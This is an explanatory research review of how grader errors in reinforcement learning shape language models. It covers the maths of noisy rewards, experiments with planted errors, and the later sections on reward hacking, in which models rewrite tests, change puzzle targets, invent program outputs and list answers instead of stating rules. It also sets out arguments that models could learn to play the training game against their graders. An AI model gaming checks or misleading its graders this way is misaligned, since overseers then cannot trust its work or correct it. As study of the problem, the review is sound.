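Errors that depend on the input are much harder to overcome. Suppose that only 2% of the labels in a collection of animal photographs are wrong, but every husky is labelled "wolf". Nothing in the data distinguishes this error from a true pattern, and more husky photographs labelled the same way would only strengthen the mistake.

In reinforcement learning, a grader that errs at random also gives the policy no fixed wrong answer to memorise, because its errors vary from one attempt to the next. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the task comes up, as with the geometry problem that Claude Opus 4.6 learned to answer wrongly.

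### Why the average reward still favours correct answers

Let $r^*$ be the true reward, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Let $a$ be the grader's false positive rate and $b$ its false negative rate. A wrong response earns $a$ on average, and a correct one earns $1-b$. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = a + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - a - b$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the grader's reward, and $J$, Youden's index, is the gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong responses. With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, wrong responses earn 0.2 on average, correct ones earn 0.9, and $J$ is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $a$. The errors shrink the gap between correct and wrong responses to 70% of its true size but don't reverse it.

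This holds even if most of the rewarded work is wrong. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the grader rewards 18 of those and 196 wrong ones, so 92% of the rewarded responses are wrong. The average reward is 0.214 overall. Correct responses average 0.9, far above that, and wrong ones average 0.2, slightly below it. Over many attempts, training therefore makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

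GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates this a little. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that the average update keeps its direction but is multiplied by

$$J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the rewards given. For a task that the policy solves half the time, the factor is about 0.70 with the grader above. For a task it solves 2% of the time, the factor is only 0.24, because errors now cause most of the variation in rewards. Random errors therefore slow learning most on the tasks that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

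Random errors also make each update less reliable. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages about the same size overall, so when the useful part shrinks to 70%, noise makes up the difference. It then takes roughly twice as many episodes ($1/0.7^2$) to estimate the right direction equally well.

Rad and colleagues turn this into a prediction about whole training runs. In the simplest version, a policy gives either a correct or a wrong response to a task, and the probability $p$ of a wrong one changes at the rate

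$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong responses die out. If it is zero, the policy has no tendency to improve or get worse, though it may drift by chance. If it is below zero, wrong responses earn more on average than correct ones and take over.

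On this account, random errors with a positive $J$ slow training but don't change its result. At $J = 0.5$, training should need roughly twice as many steps. The policy must already be able to produce a correct response, since otherwise training has no correct responses to reinforce.

The prediction changes if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as it often does. Errors weaken the effect of the rewards but not that of the penalty, so the two balance at a lower success rate. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that this final rate is lower than with correct rewards, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues also find that the balance depends on $J$ when they add a penalty to their equation.

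### Experiments with planted errors

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test suites' verdicts at random. They used no penalty and ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps. The table gives the share of 594 other problems that the trained model solved on its first attempt. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

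| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. Training with a grader slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. But the runs were too short to show whether the policies trained on noisy rewards would eventually have caught up.

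GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why the two graders with a $J$ of 0.3 gave different results. For a task that the policy solves 13% of the time, the formula above leaves 52% of the normal update if the grader makes only false negatives, and 23% if it makes only false positives. For a task that the policy solves 87% of the time, the two figures swap. The difference between the graders therefore doesn't show that random false positives always do more harm than random false negatives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, but cautions that its design can't separate their effects, because swapping the rates leaves the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged.

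The main experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* used Qwen3 8B, 374 short Python problems and groups of 16 responses. Each time a problem came up, the researchers decided at random, with a set probability, whether to invert every test result in the group. Late in training, the policy's average score was 89.0% with correct verdicts. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered that average by less than one point, and inverting 30% lowered it by two points. The best score in each run fell by 8 points with 40% inverted and by 30 points with 50% inverted.

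These results don't establish a safe error rate, as the paper acknowledges. With 20% of groups inverted, the margin of error runs from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain, and all the scores come from the same 90 test problems.

Inverting a whole group is also a mild kind of error. The comparisons within each group are either all kept or all reversed, so inverting a share $p$ of groups multiplies the average advantage by $(1-2p)$. Errors on single responses can create false contrasts, as when the grader rejects one response in a group that is entirely correct. With a 10% error rate on each response, the grader will reject at least one response in 81% of all-correct groups of 16.

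As expected, inverting 10% of whole groups did less harm in the experiment, lowering the best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while inverting 10% of single responses lowered it to 86.4%. The 86.4% figure comes from only two runs. Errors in practice probably fall between the two patterns, since Xin found that mathematical checkers' mistakes are partly correlated within groups.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, also flipped rewards for whole questions, but in mathematics and with PPO. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.82% on the MATH-500 test and reached 75.85% with correct rewards. It still reached 72.02% with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, which makes $J$ only 0.2, but it didn't learn at 50%, where $J$ is zero.

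In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. $J$ was 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse. The sign of $J$ gives the direction of the average update, but actual training takes a limited number of noisy steps, and this noise evidently harms some models much more than others.

El Mansouri and colleagues found equally large differences between models. They trained small models on school mathematics (GSM8K) or competition mathematics (MATH), using Dr. GRPO and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the table, the grader accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones, so $J$ was 0.7 throughout. The last column shows the effect of correcting for known error rates.

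| Model | Test | Correct rewards | Random errors | Random errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |

The losses range from 1.8 to 12.8 points at the same $J$. Some of this variation may not come from the errors. Llama-3.2-3B did better at $J = 0.3$ than at $J = 0.7$, and the corrected Llama-3.2-1B beat the version trained on correct rewards by more than five points. Gupta and Joshi also note that these runs left out GRPO's usual cap on the size of updates, and that restoring it in a short test raised the score with noisy rewards by about six points.

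### Correcting for known error rates

The correction adapts a method for supervised learning from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013). If someone knows both error rates, they can replace the grader's reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, an accepted response now gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. A correct response is accepted 90% of the time, so its reward averages 1, and a wrong response's reward averages 0, which are the true rewards.

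In ordinary GRPO this correction has no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. The errors had weakened the rewards relative to the penalty, and this restores their strength. But it amplifies wrong verdicts as much as right ones and adds no information about which are wrong.

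To use the correction with real reward models, El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates on a fifth of the training problems, for which they had the correct answers. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a correction that needs only the false negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method estimates this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. In tests with artificial false negatives that depended on an answer's format, the correction raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it raised the score by between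 1.2 and 2.8 points.

The same study found damage outside the training task. After training with uncorrected errors, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Most of the other experiments tested policies only on tasks like the training tasks, so they could have missed such losses.

### When the wrong answer is the model's own

These corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) broke this assumption by replacing answer keys with wrong answers that the model had given. This is the reinforcement learning version of the mislabelled huskies. An arbitrary wrong key seldom matches anything the model writes, so it mostly produces false negatives. A key taken from the model's own mistakes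 also rewards an answer that the model is already inclined to give, and does so on every attempt.

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell steadily as the share of replaced keys grew, with an average loss over five mathematics tests of 1.5 points when 10% of keys were replaced and 9.8 points when all were. Only rechecking the keys helped. Cai and colleagues' correction failed on these errors even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, because an average rate doesn't show which questions have a wrong key.

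The loss at 10% is small, and some of the planted keys were correct. Even so, the study limits what we can conclude from experiments with random flips. A training set with many wrong keys can have the same error rate as a grader that errs at random, but more training can entrench the mistakes from the keys, whereas it would average out the grader's.

### The dispute over random rewards

If a coin toss decides every reward, $J$ is zero and the policy shouldn't improve. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an apparent exception. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

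Shao and colleagues attribute this to the cap on GRPO's updates. Suppose the cap stops reinforcing a word once its probability has risen by a fifth. A word with a probability of 90% can't rise that far, so the cap never affects it, but a rare word soon reaches the limit. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but the cap blocks more of the upward pushes on rare words. The net effect favours what the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code. That habit happens to work well on mathematics.

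A second explanation is that the model had seen the test during its earlier training, so random rewards merely helped it recall answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a test that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, though. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Qwen and Llama models both improved with random rewards on some logic tasks that suited their existing abilities. It concludes that the match between model and task matters more than contamination alone.

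Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that the cap's bias is too small to explain the gains. They attribute the gains to the model's strength. A model that is usually right produces few wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce, so these rewards harm it less. They also find that under random rewards, the cap mainly changes how varied the model's responses are.

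*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on newly generated arithmetic problems, using versions of one OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its original training. A version from the end of the main phase solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3. A version saved shortly afterwards, early in a phase with more carefully selected text, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

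Mao and colleagues then trained both versions on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, that version gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier version gained 2.9. Both versions trained on the same accidentally rewarded wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this difference.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%. Training probably made an ability the model already had easier to use, since random text and random rewards can't have taught it arithmetic. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be as shallow as producing answers more reliably.

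Of twelve versions from the later phase, only three gained more than 10 points on average from random rewards. The average effects ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Chance may account for part of the positive averages, because a policy that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points through random drift but can gain many more.

The dispute isn't settled, but it affects how to read the other experiments. If a model can gain 20 points on a test from rewards assigned by coin toss, a good score after training with a noisy grader is weak evidence that the model learned much from the grader. This objection applies less to Lv and colleagues' result, even though it relies on a Qwen model and MATH-500. Their model failed to learn when rewards were flipped on half the questions, so the small remaining signal must have contributed to its success when 40% were flipped.

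### What accuracy can't reveal about goals

The experiments measure how often a trained policy answers correctly. This measure can't distinguish a model that aims to write working code from one that aims only to pass the tests. As long as the errors are random and $J$ is positive, a correct program gets more reward on average than a wrong one, so both models do best by writing correct code.

A policy that stays accurate when 20% or 40% of the grader's verdicts are wrong could therefore be either kind. Rewards can favour one kind over the other only if some of the grader's errors are predictable enough for a policy to act on them.

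## When do consistent grader errors change what a model does?

A policy can learn to cause grader errors that follow a rule, but not random ones. Egashira and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on arithmetic with a grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. The model solved 21% of the problems before training and 82% afterwards. When the grader instead accepted every response containing the word "python", the trained model solved 0.6%.

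### Four courses of training

The problems were sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers could plant errors in the grader and still record the true reward. They also trained OLMo3-7B on the same task. Both models were trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new questions, with four responses to each question.

In an ideal run, the true reward rises as it does with a perfect grader. In a delayed run, it rises more slowly but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, it levels off well below that level, and in a collapse, it falls, sometimes to almost zero. The table gives each trained model's success rate on 500 new sums.

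| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
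| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo with random false negatives was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training, so "delayed" understates the effect. The broad pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

Consistent false negatives mostly slow learning, even in an extreme case where the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both then learned the arithmetic. A model can get around a false negative only if some correct response to the task would pass, so it can't learn a subject from a grader that rejects every correct answer in that subject.

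The plateaus occur because the rewards stop varying. By about step 50, the grader that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave, which left the policy with almost nothing to learn from.

Grader errors that nobody introduced on purpose can cause a milder decline. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the medical policy trained with a weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with a strong judge was still improving at the end.

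### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Rewarding a word also changed the rest of the policies' answers. When the trigger (the property that makes the grader err) was "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote a short program and made up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637.

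Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses that contain the trigger, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are their advantages under a perfect grader. Suppose two of four responses are correct, so the correct ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger is "Certainly" and it appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A positive value means responses with the trigger tend to be better than other responses to the same question.

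To see how this value combines with a trigger's starting frequency, the researchers tested about 60 phrases of three words, with a separate training run for each. Every phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. These four show the pattern:

| Phrase the grader rewards | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
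| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A frequent trigger becomes more common during training whether or not it helps, and its conditional advantage determines which other behavior becomes more common with it. The trigger "to the result" appears in ordinary working ("add 776.7711 to the result"), so the policy trained on it kept solving many sums, and training reached a plateau. The trigger "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy trained on it repeated the prompt over and over without answering.

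When the trigger is rarer, rewards for honest work have more influence. "Add the first" tends to accompany correct working, so those rewards made the phrase more common, and the grader then accepted more and more wrong answers that contained it. "Let me verify" tended to accompany wrong answers, and it became less common even though the grader gave full reward to every response containing it. At a frequency of 5.9%, about 78% of groups of four would have no response with the phrase. In those groups, training reinforced correct answers that lacked it, and this probably outweighed the rewards for using the phrase in other groups.

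"Rare" means about 5% in this experiment. It therefore says little about tricks that a policy stumbles on once in thousands of attempts.

### Near misses on one side

A grader that accepts fewer wrong answers can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that tolerated near misses so that it accepted them only above the right answer or only below it. This lowered the false positive rate at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo.

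Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers are usually off by up to 5. If the grader's error is symmetric and it accepts anything from 90 to 110, aiming at 100 reliably earns the reward, but greater precision earns nothing extra. If the error is one-sided and the grader accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 fails about half the time and aiming at 105 nearly always succeeds, so the policy is rewarded for overestimating. This example is simplified, but it fits the researchers' explanation that one-sided errors push the policy towards overestimating or underestimating.

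### Occasional checks by a trusted grader

As a remedy, the researchers used the perfect grader on some steps and the faulty one on the rest. When they used the perfect grader on one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. This only slowed the collapse with "python", but using the perfect grader on every second step prevented it.

Even where accuracy recovered, the policy usually kept using the trigger that the faulty grader rewarded. It learned to combine the trigger with correct work, so the faulty grader accepted everything and only the steps scored by the trusted grader still trained it to do arithmetic correctly. If the faulty grader had then scored every step, its rewards would not have kept the answers correct.

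Penalising accepted errors directly worked better than ordinary GRPO in a small experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026). Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. In an earlier stage of training, 30% of the examples had copied the hint. After ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted responses and trained the model away from the wrong ones, 95.2% of responses were correct.

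Copying the hint always gives a wrong answer, so a model couldn't use this exploit and still answer correctly, as it could with "Certainly". Moya and colleagues also prove that reliably detecting the grader's errors requires some outside check, because the grader's record of a training run looks the same whether the responses it accepted were right or wrong.

### Cheating inherited from another model

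Egashira and colleagues chose the triggers themselves. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead gave policies a loophole that real coding environments sometimes have. The policy gets a file with a number puzzle, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, and a second file with the test. It returns both files, so it can solve the puzzle, change the puzzle or rewrite the test. The reward depends on whether the returned test passes. The researchers separately checked whether the policy had solved the original puzzle, but didn't use this result in training.

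With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, changed the target to a number it could reach. On the puzzle above, it made 175 and rewrote the target as 175.

The researchers then trained the six models that hadn't cheated to imitate 15,599 responses by OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept every response that passed the test, a common way of filtering such data, so about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) showed cheating. The six models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. But two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, began cheating within 100 steps, and cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of responses while their success on the real puzzles fell.

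None of these six models had cheated without the imitation stage, and two cheated with it, so comparing two of six with two of eight understates the change. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test almost every time, while Qwen2.5-3B, which hadn't seen the examples, changed the puzzle. Models differed a great deal in how easily they learned to cheat. Llama-3.1-8B resisted throughout, and Llama-3.2-3B cheated in under 20% of responses. In a further test with a smaller set of 2,000 examples, 5% of which showed cheating, Llama-3.2-3B cheated in about 80% of responses, so some of the apparent resistance was due to too little exposure.

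### Lists instead of rules

A policy can also discover an exploit without any examples of it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which the model sees descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must state a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker tests only whether the answer gives every train the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

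To detect answers that list trains instead of stating a rule, the researchers renamed the trains and applied the same answer again, since only a real rule still works after the renaming. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with the label checker and one with this stricter check. In the copy trained with the label checker, rewards under the two checks rose together until about step 250, so someone measuring that checker's errors during the first 200 steps would have found almost none. The reward from the label checker then kept climbing while the reward from the stricter check levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the copy trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero.

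Finished models also list trains instead of finding a rule. GPT-5 Nano did so on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and found a real rule on only 3% of them. None of the models that the researchers believed were trained without RLVR used this shortcut. However, OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods in detail, and two Olmo-3 models trained with RLVR never used the shortcut. Olmo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning than Olmo-3, used it on 13 of 1,000 puzzles. The controlled experiment is much better evidence that the checker causes the behaviour, although it covers only one kind of task.

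### When a rare error spreads

These experiments suggest that even a low rate of grader error can change what a model does if the same error recurs across tasks, the model can produce outputs that trigger it, and those outputs get a higher reward than doing the task correctly.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of repeating the same wrong answer across problems. A tiny network was trained on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of errors fixed. When every problem had a different wrong answer, training cut the wrong share of rewarded answers from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the wrong share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs. At a higher learning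 rate, the wrong share rose by 60 percentage points.

The same weights produce the answers to every problem, so rejecting a wrong answer on one problem also makes it less likely on others. In a simplified analysis, Li and colleagues find that a shared wrong answer tends to gain ground when

$$u > \bar V$$

where $u$ is roughly the share of the policy's uses of that answer that the grader accepts, and $\bar V$ is the share of all its responses that the grader accepts. The condition covers only one of several influences, so it doesn't predict exactly where growth begins. It does imply that an exploit can gain ground early and lose it later, as honest work succeeds more often.

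The false positives in Zhang's runs with weak Python tests may not have grown because each test suite accepted different wrong programs, whereas rewriting the test file works on every puzzle in Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, but it matters for deciding which grader errors to fix. Two repairs removed the same number of errors from their grader, yet at the higher learning rate, removing the shared error left the policy 38 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones.

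Whether a policy finds a grader's error depends on what it already tends to write. Egashira and colleagues also trained a chat version of a Qwen model that never wrote "python", and it learned almost as if the grader made no errors. Errors that depended on response length were also harder to exploit, unless the rewarded length was close to the policy's usual length.

Chance also affects whether consistent errors change what a model does. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a model judge in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tracked 325 coding runs to see when hacks made up at least half of the responses. Policies that hacked more at the start didn't always reach that level sooner, and some that hacked very little at first found the exploit and quickly came to use it often. Sampling more responses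 per task made hacking reach that level earlier. With 512 responses per step, as in DeepSeek's run, a trick that appears once in 1,000 responses would turn up about every second step.

For training to favor an exploit, the exploit has to earn more reward than honest work. Honest work earns little on hard tasks, which fits the finding by Helff and colleagues that 458 of 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. The same comparison may also explain what happened when Egashira and colleagues made "python" earn the undeserved reward only some of the time. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit it. An exploit that works half the time earns more than honest work at the start, when about a fifth of answers are correct, but less once the policy solves most of the sums.

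### A loss of accuracy isn't a new goal

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of them Qwen models, and may not hold for other models. In Countdown-Code, Llama-3.1-8B resisted the same data and training that led two Qwen models to cheat. Larger models might find more exploits, but they also succeed more often at honest work, and the small-model results don't show which effect would be stronger.

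The results also concern only behaviour. A policy that writes "python" and invents a number has learned a habit that earned reward. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the policy represents a grader or would change its answer if it believed the grader had changed. Khalifa and colleagues similarly argue of their own models that reward hacking needs only a loophole, not a hidden agenda.

After training on the number puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 38% of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3% before this training. It often cheated in a new way, writing the expected outputs into the program instead of rewriting the test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that their models learned a general disposition to exploit the reward. But the HumanEval prompts used nearly the same wording and file format as the puzzles, including the statement that only a passing test earns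 a reward. The model may have learned to cheat when given that kind of prompt. That is broader than a single trick but much narrower than a goal of getting high verdicts.

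## Can rare episodes decide which goal a model learns?

Suppose the grader's verdict and the intended outcome agree in 98% of training episodes. Only the other 2% can favour a model that aims at one over a model that aims at the other. Experiments with small networks show that a few percent of unusual cases can change what a network learns to pursue, but also that a network can memorise such cases as exceptions and otherwise behave as before.

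### Why training could favour the verdict

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a future model called Alex. Its developers train it with human feedback on many kinds of task, and it comes to understand its training well, including the habits of the people who score it. Those people are sometimes wrong, and when Alex knows better, an honest answer earns less reward than the answer they expect. Cotra compares this to the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If that model discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding the discovery.

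Cotra says a model is "playing the training game" if it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its graders and knowingly disregards their intent wherever that gets more reward. This strategy gets more reward overall than honesty if training contains even a few situations in which the model could realise that dishonesty is rewarded more. Fixing the flaws that developers notice changes which kinds of dishonesty are rewarded, but honesty can match the strategy only once none are left.

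*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives an example of two goals that earn the same reward in training. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only round gold things it ever sees, then a model that wants round gold things also earns full reward. A single gold button would separate the two goals, because collecting it would satisfy only the second. Similarly, episodes in which the grader's verdict doesn't match the actual outcome separate the goal of achieving the outcome from the goal of getting a favorable verdict.

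Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, apply the argument to a coding agent whose tests include some wrong ones. An agent that wants to pass only the correct tests loses reward on the others, so the intended motivation doesn't earn the maximum. They describe three kinds of motivation that could: a desire for reward itself or something very close to it, a long-term aim that the agent can achieve only by doing well in training, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together collect all the reward. The argument therefore counts more strongly against the intended aim than for reward-seeking, because a patchwork can earn just as much.

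### What an edge of 2% is worth

The average extra reward per episode from seeking the verdict instead of the outcome is

$$g = d f v - c$$

Here $d$ is the share of episodes that diverge, $f$ is the share of those in which the model can predict the verdict and act on it, $v$ is the extra reward it earns in each such episode, and $c$ is the average reward it loses by attending to the grader. If 2% of episodes diverge, the model predicts the verdict in all of them, $v$ is 1 and $c$ is 0, the edge is 0.02 per episode. If the model predicts the verdict in only a quarter of them, the edge is 0.005. If thinking about the grader uses up so much of a limited response that success on ordinary tasks falls by two percentage points, the 0.02 edge disappears.

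An edge of 0.02 sounds negligible, but it can build up over a long run. *Physics of RL* (2026) treats responses that reason about reward and responses that don't as competitors, each spreading according to the reward it earns. Without its refinements, the model reduces to the replicator equation from evolutionary biology:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, g\, p(1-p)$$

A reward-seeking response has probability $p$ and edge $g$, and the learning rate is $\eta$. If $p$ starts at 0.1%, it reaches 50% after a time of $6.9/(\eta g)$. An edge of 0.02 therefore takes 50 times as long as an edge of 1, but $p$ ends up at the same value if nothing counteracts the increase.

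GRPO can enlarge the edge because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards across the responses to a task. Suppose one of 16 responses passes by exploiting the grader and the other 15 fail. The exploit's advantage is then 4.13 above that of the others, instead of 1 without the division. If 2% of tasks are like this, the average edge is 0.083 instead of 0.02.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model has the opposite effect, because it favors the aims the model already has. Suppose the model in effect picks one of the two aims at the start of each response, and the penalty is the KL divergence from the starting model multiplied by a weight $\beta$. Maximizing reward minus this penalty multiplies the starting odds of reward-seeking by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is its edge in average reward. With an edge of 0.02, a starting probability of 0.1% rises to only about 0.3%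 if $\beta$ is 0.02, but to about 96% if $\beta$ is 0.002. So whether a 2% edge outweighs an existing preference depends on how strongly training penalizes change and how long it runs.

A preference for simple goals probably gives neither aim much advantage over the other. Carlsmith points out that a capable model needs to understand both the task and the reward process anyway, so the only extra complexity comes from making one of these concepts its goal. Even picking one concept out of $2^{50}$ takes only 50 bits, which at one parameter per bit is 50 parameters in a model that may have a trillion.

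A goal's familiarity may matter more than its simplicity. Developers describe the intended behaviour to a model repeatedly before and during reinforcement learning, which could give the intended goal a large early advantage. Mallen and Shlegeris compare reward to evidence that updates a prior. They expect the prior to keep some influence because developers stop training before models reach the behaviour that earns the most reward. Cotra thinks it is dangerous to count on this, arguing that a training method strong enough to produce a transformative model is unlikely to fail in exactly the way that would keep the model honest.

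### Displaced coins and cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how rare episodes affect the goal an agent learns. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end. The agents still played well, but they had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

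The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin, and higher percentages helped more. The agents normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% would be about 2,000.

In the analogy with graders, the coin is the verdict, because reaching it earns the reward. The end of the level is the intended outcome, and the displaced coins are grader errors. Langosco and colleagues wanted their agents to pursue the coin, so displacing it in 2% of levels helped. For a developer who wants a model to pursue the intended outcome, a similar effect would be harmful. If the analogy holds, grader errors in 2% of tasks could teach the model to pursue the verdict instead.

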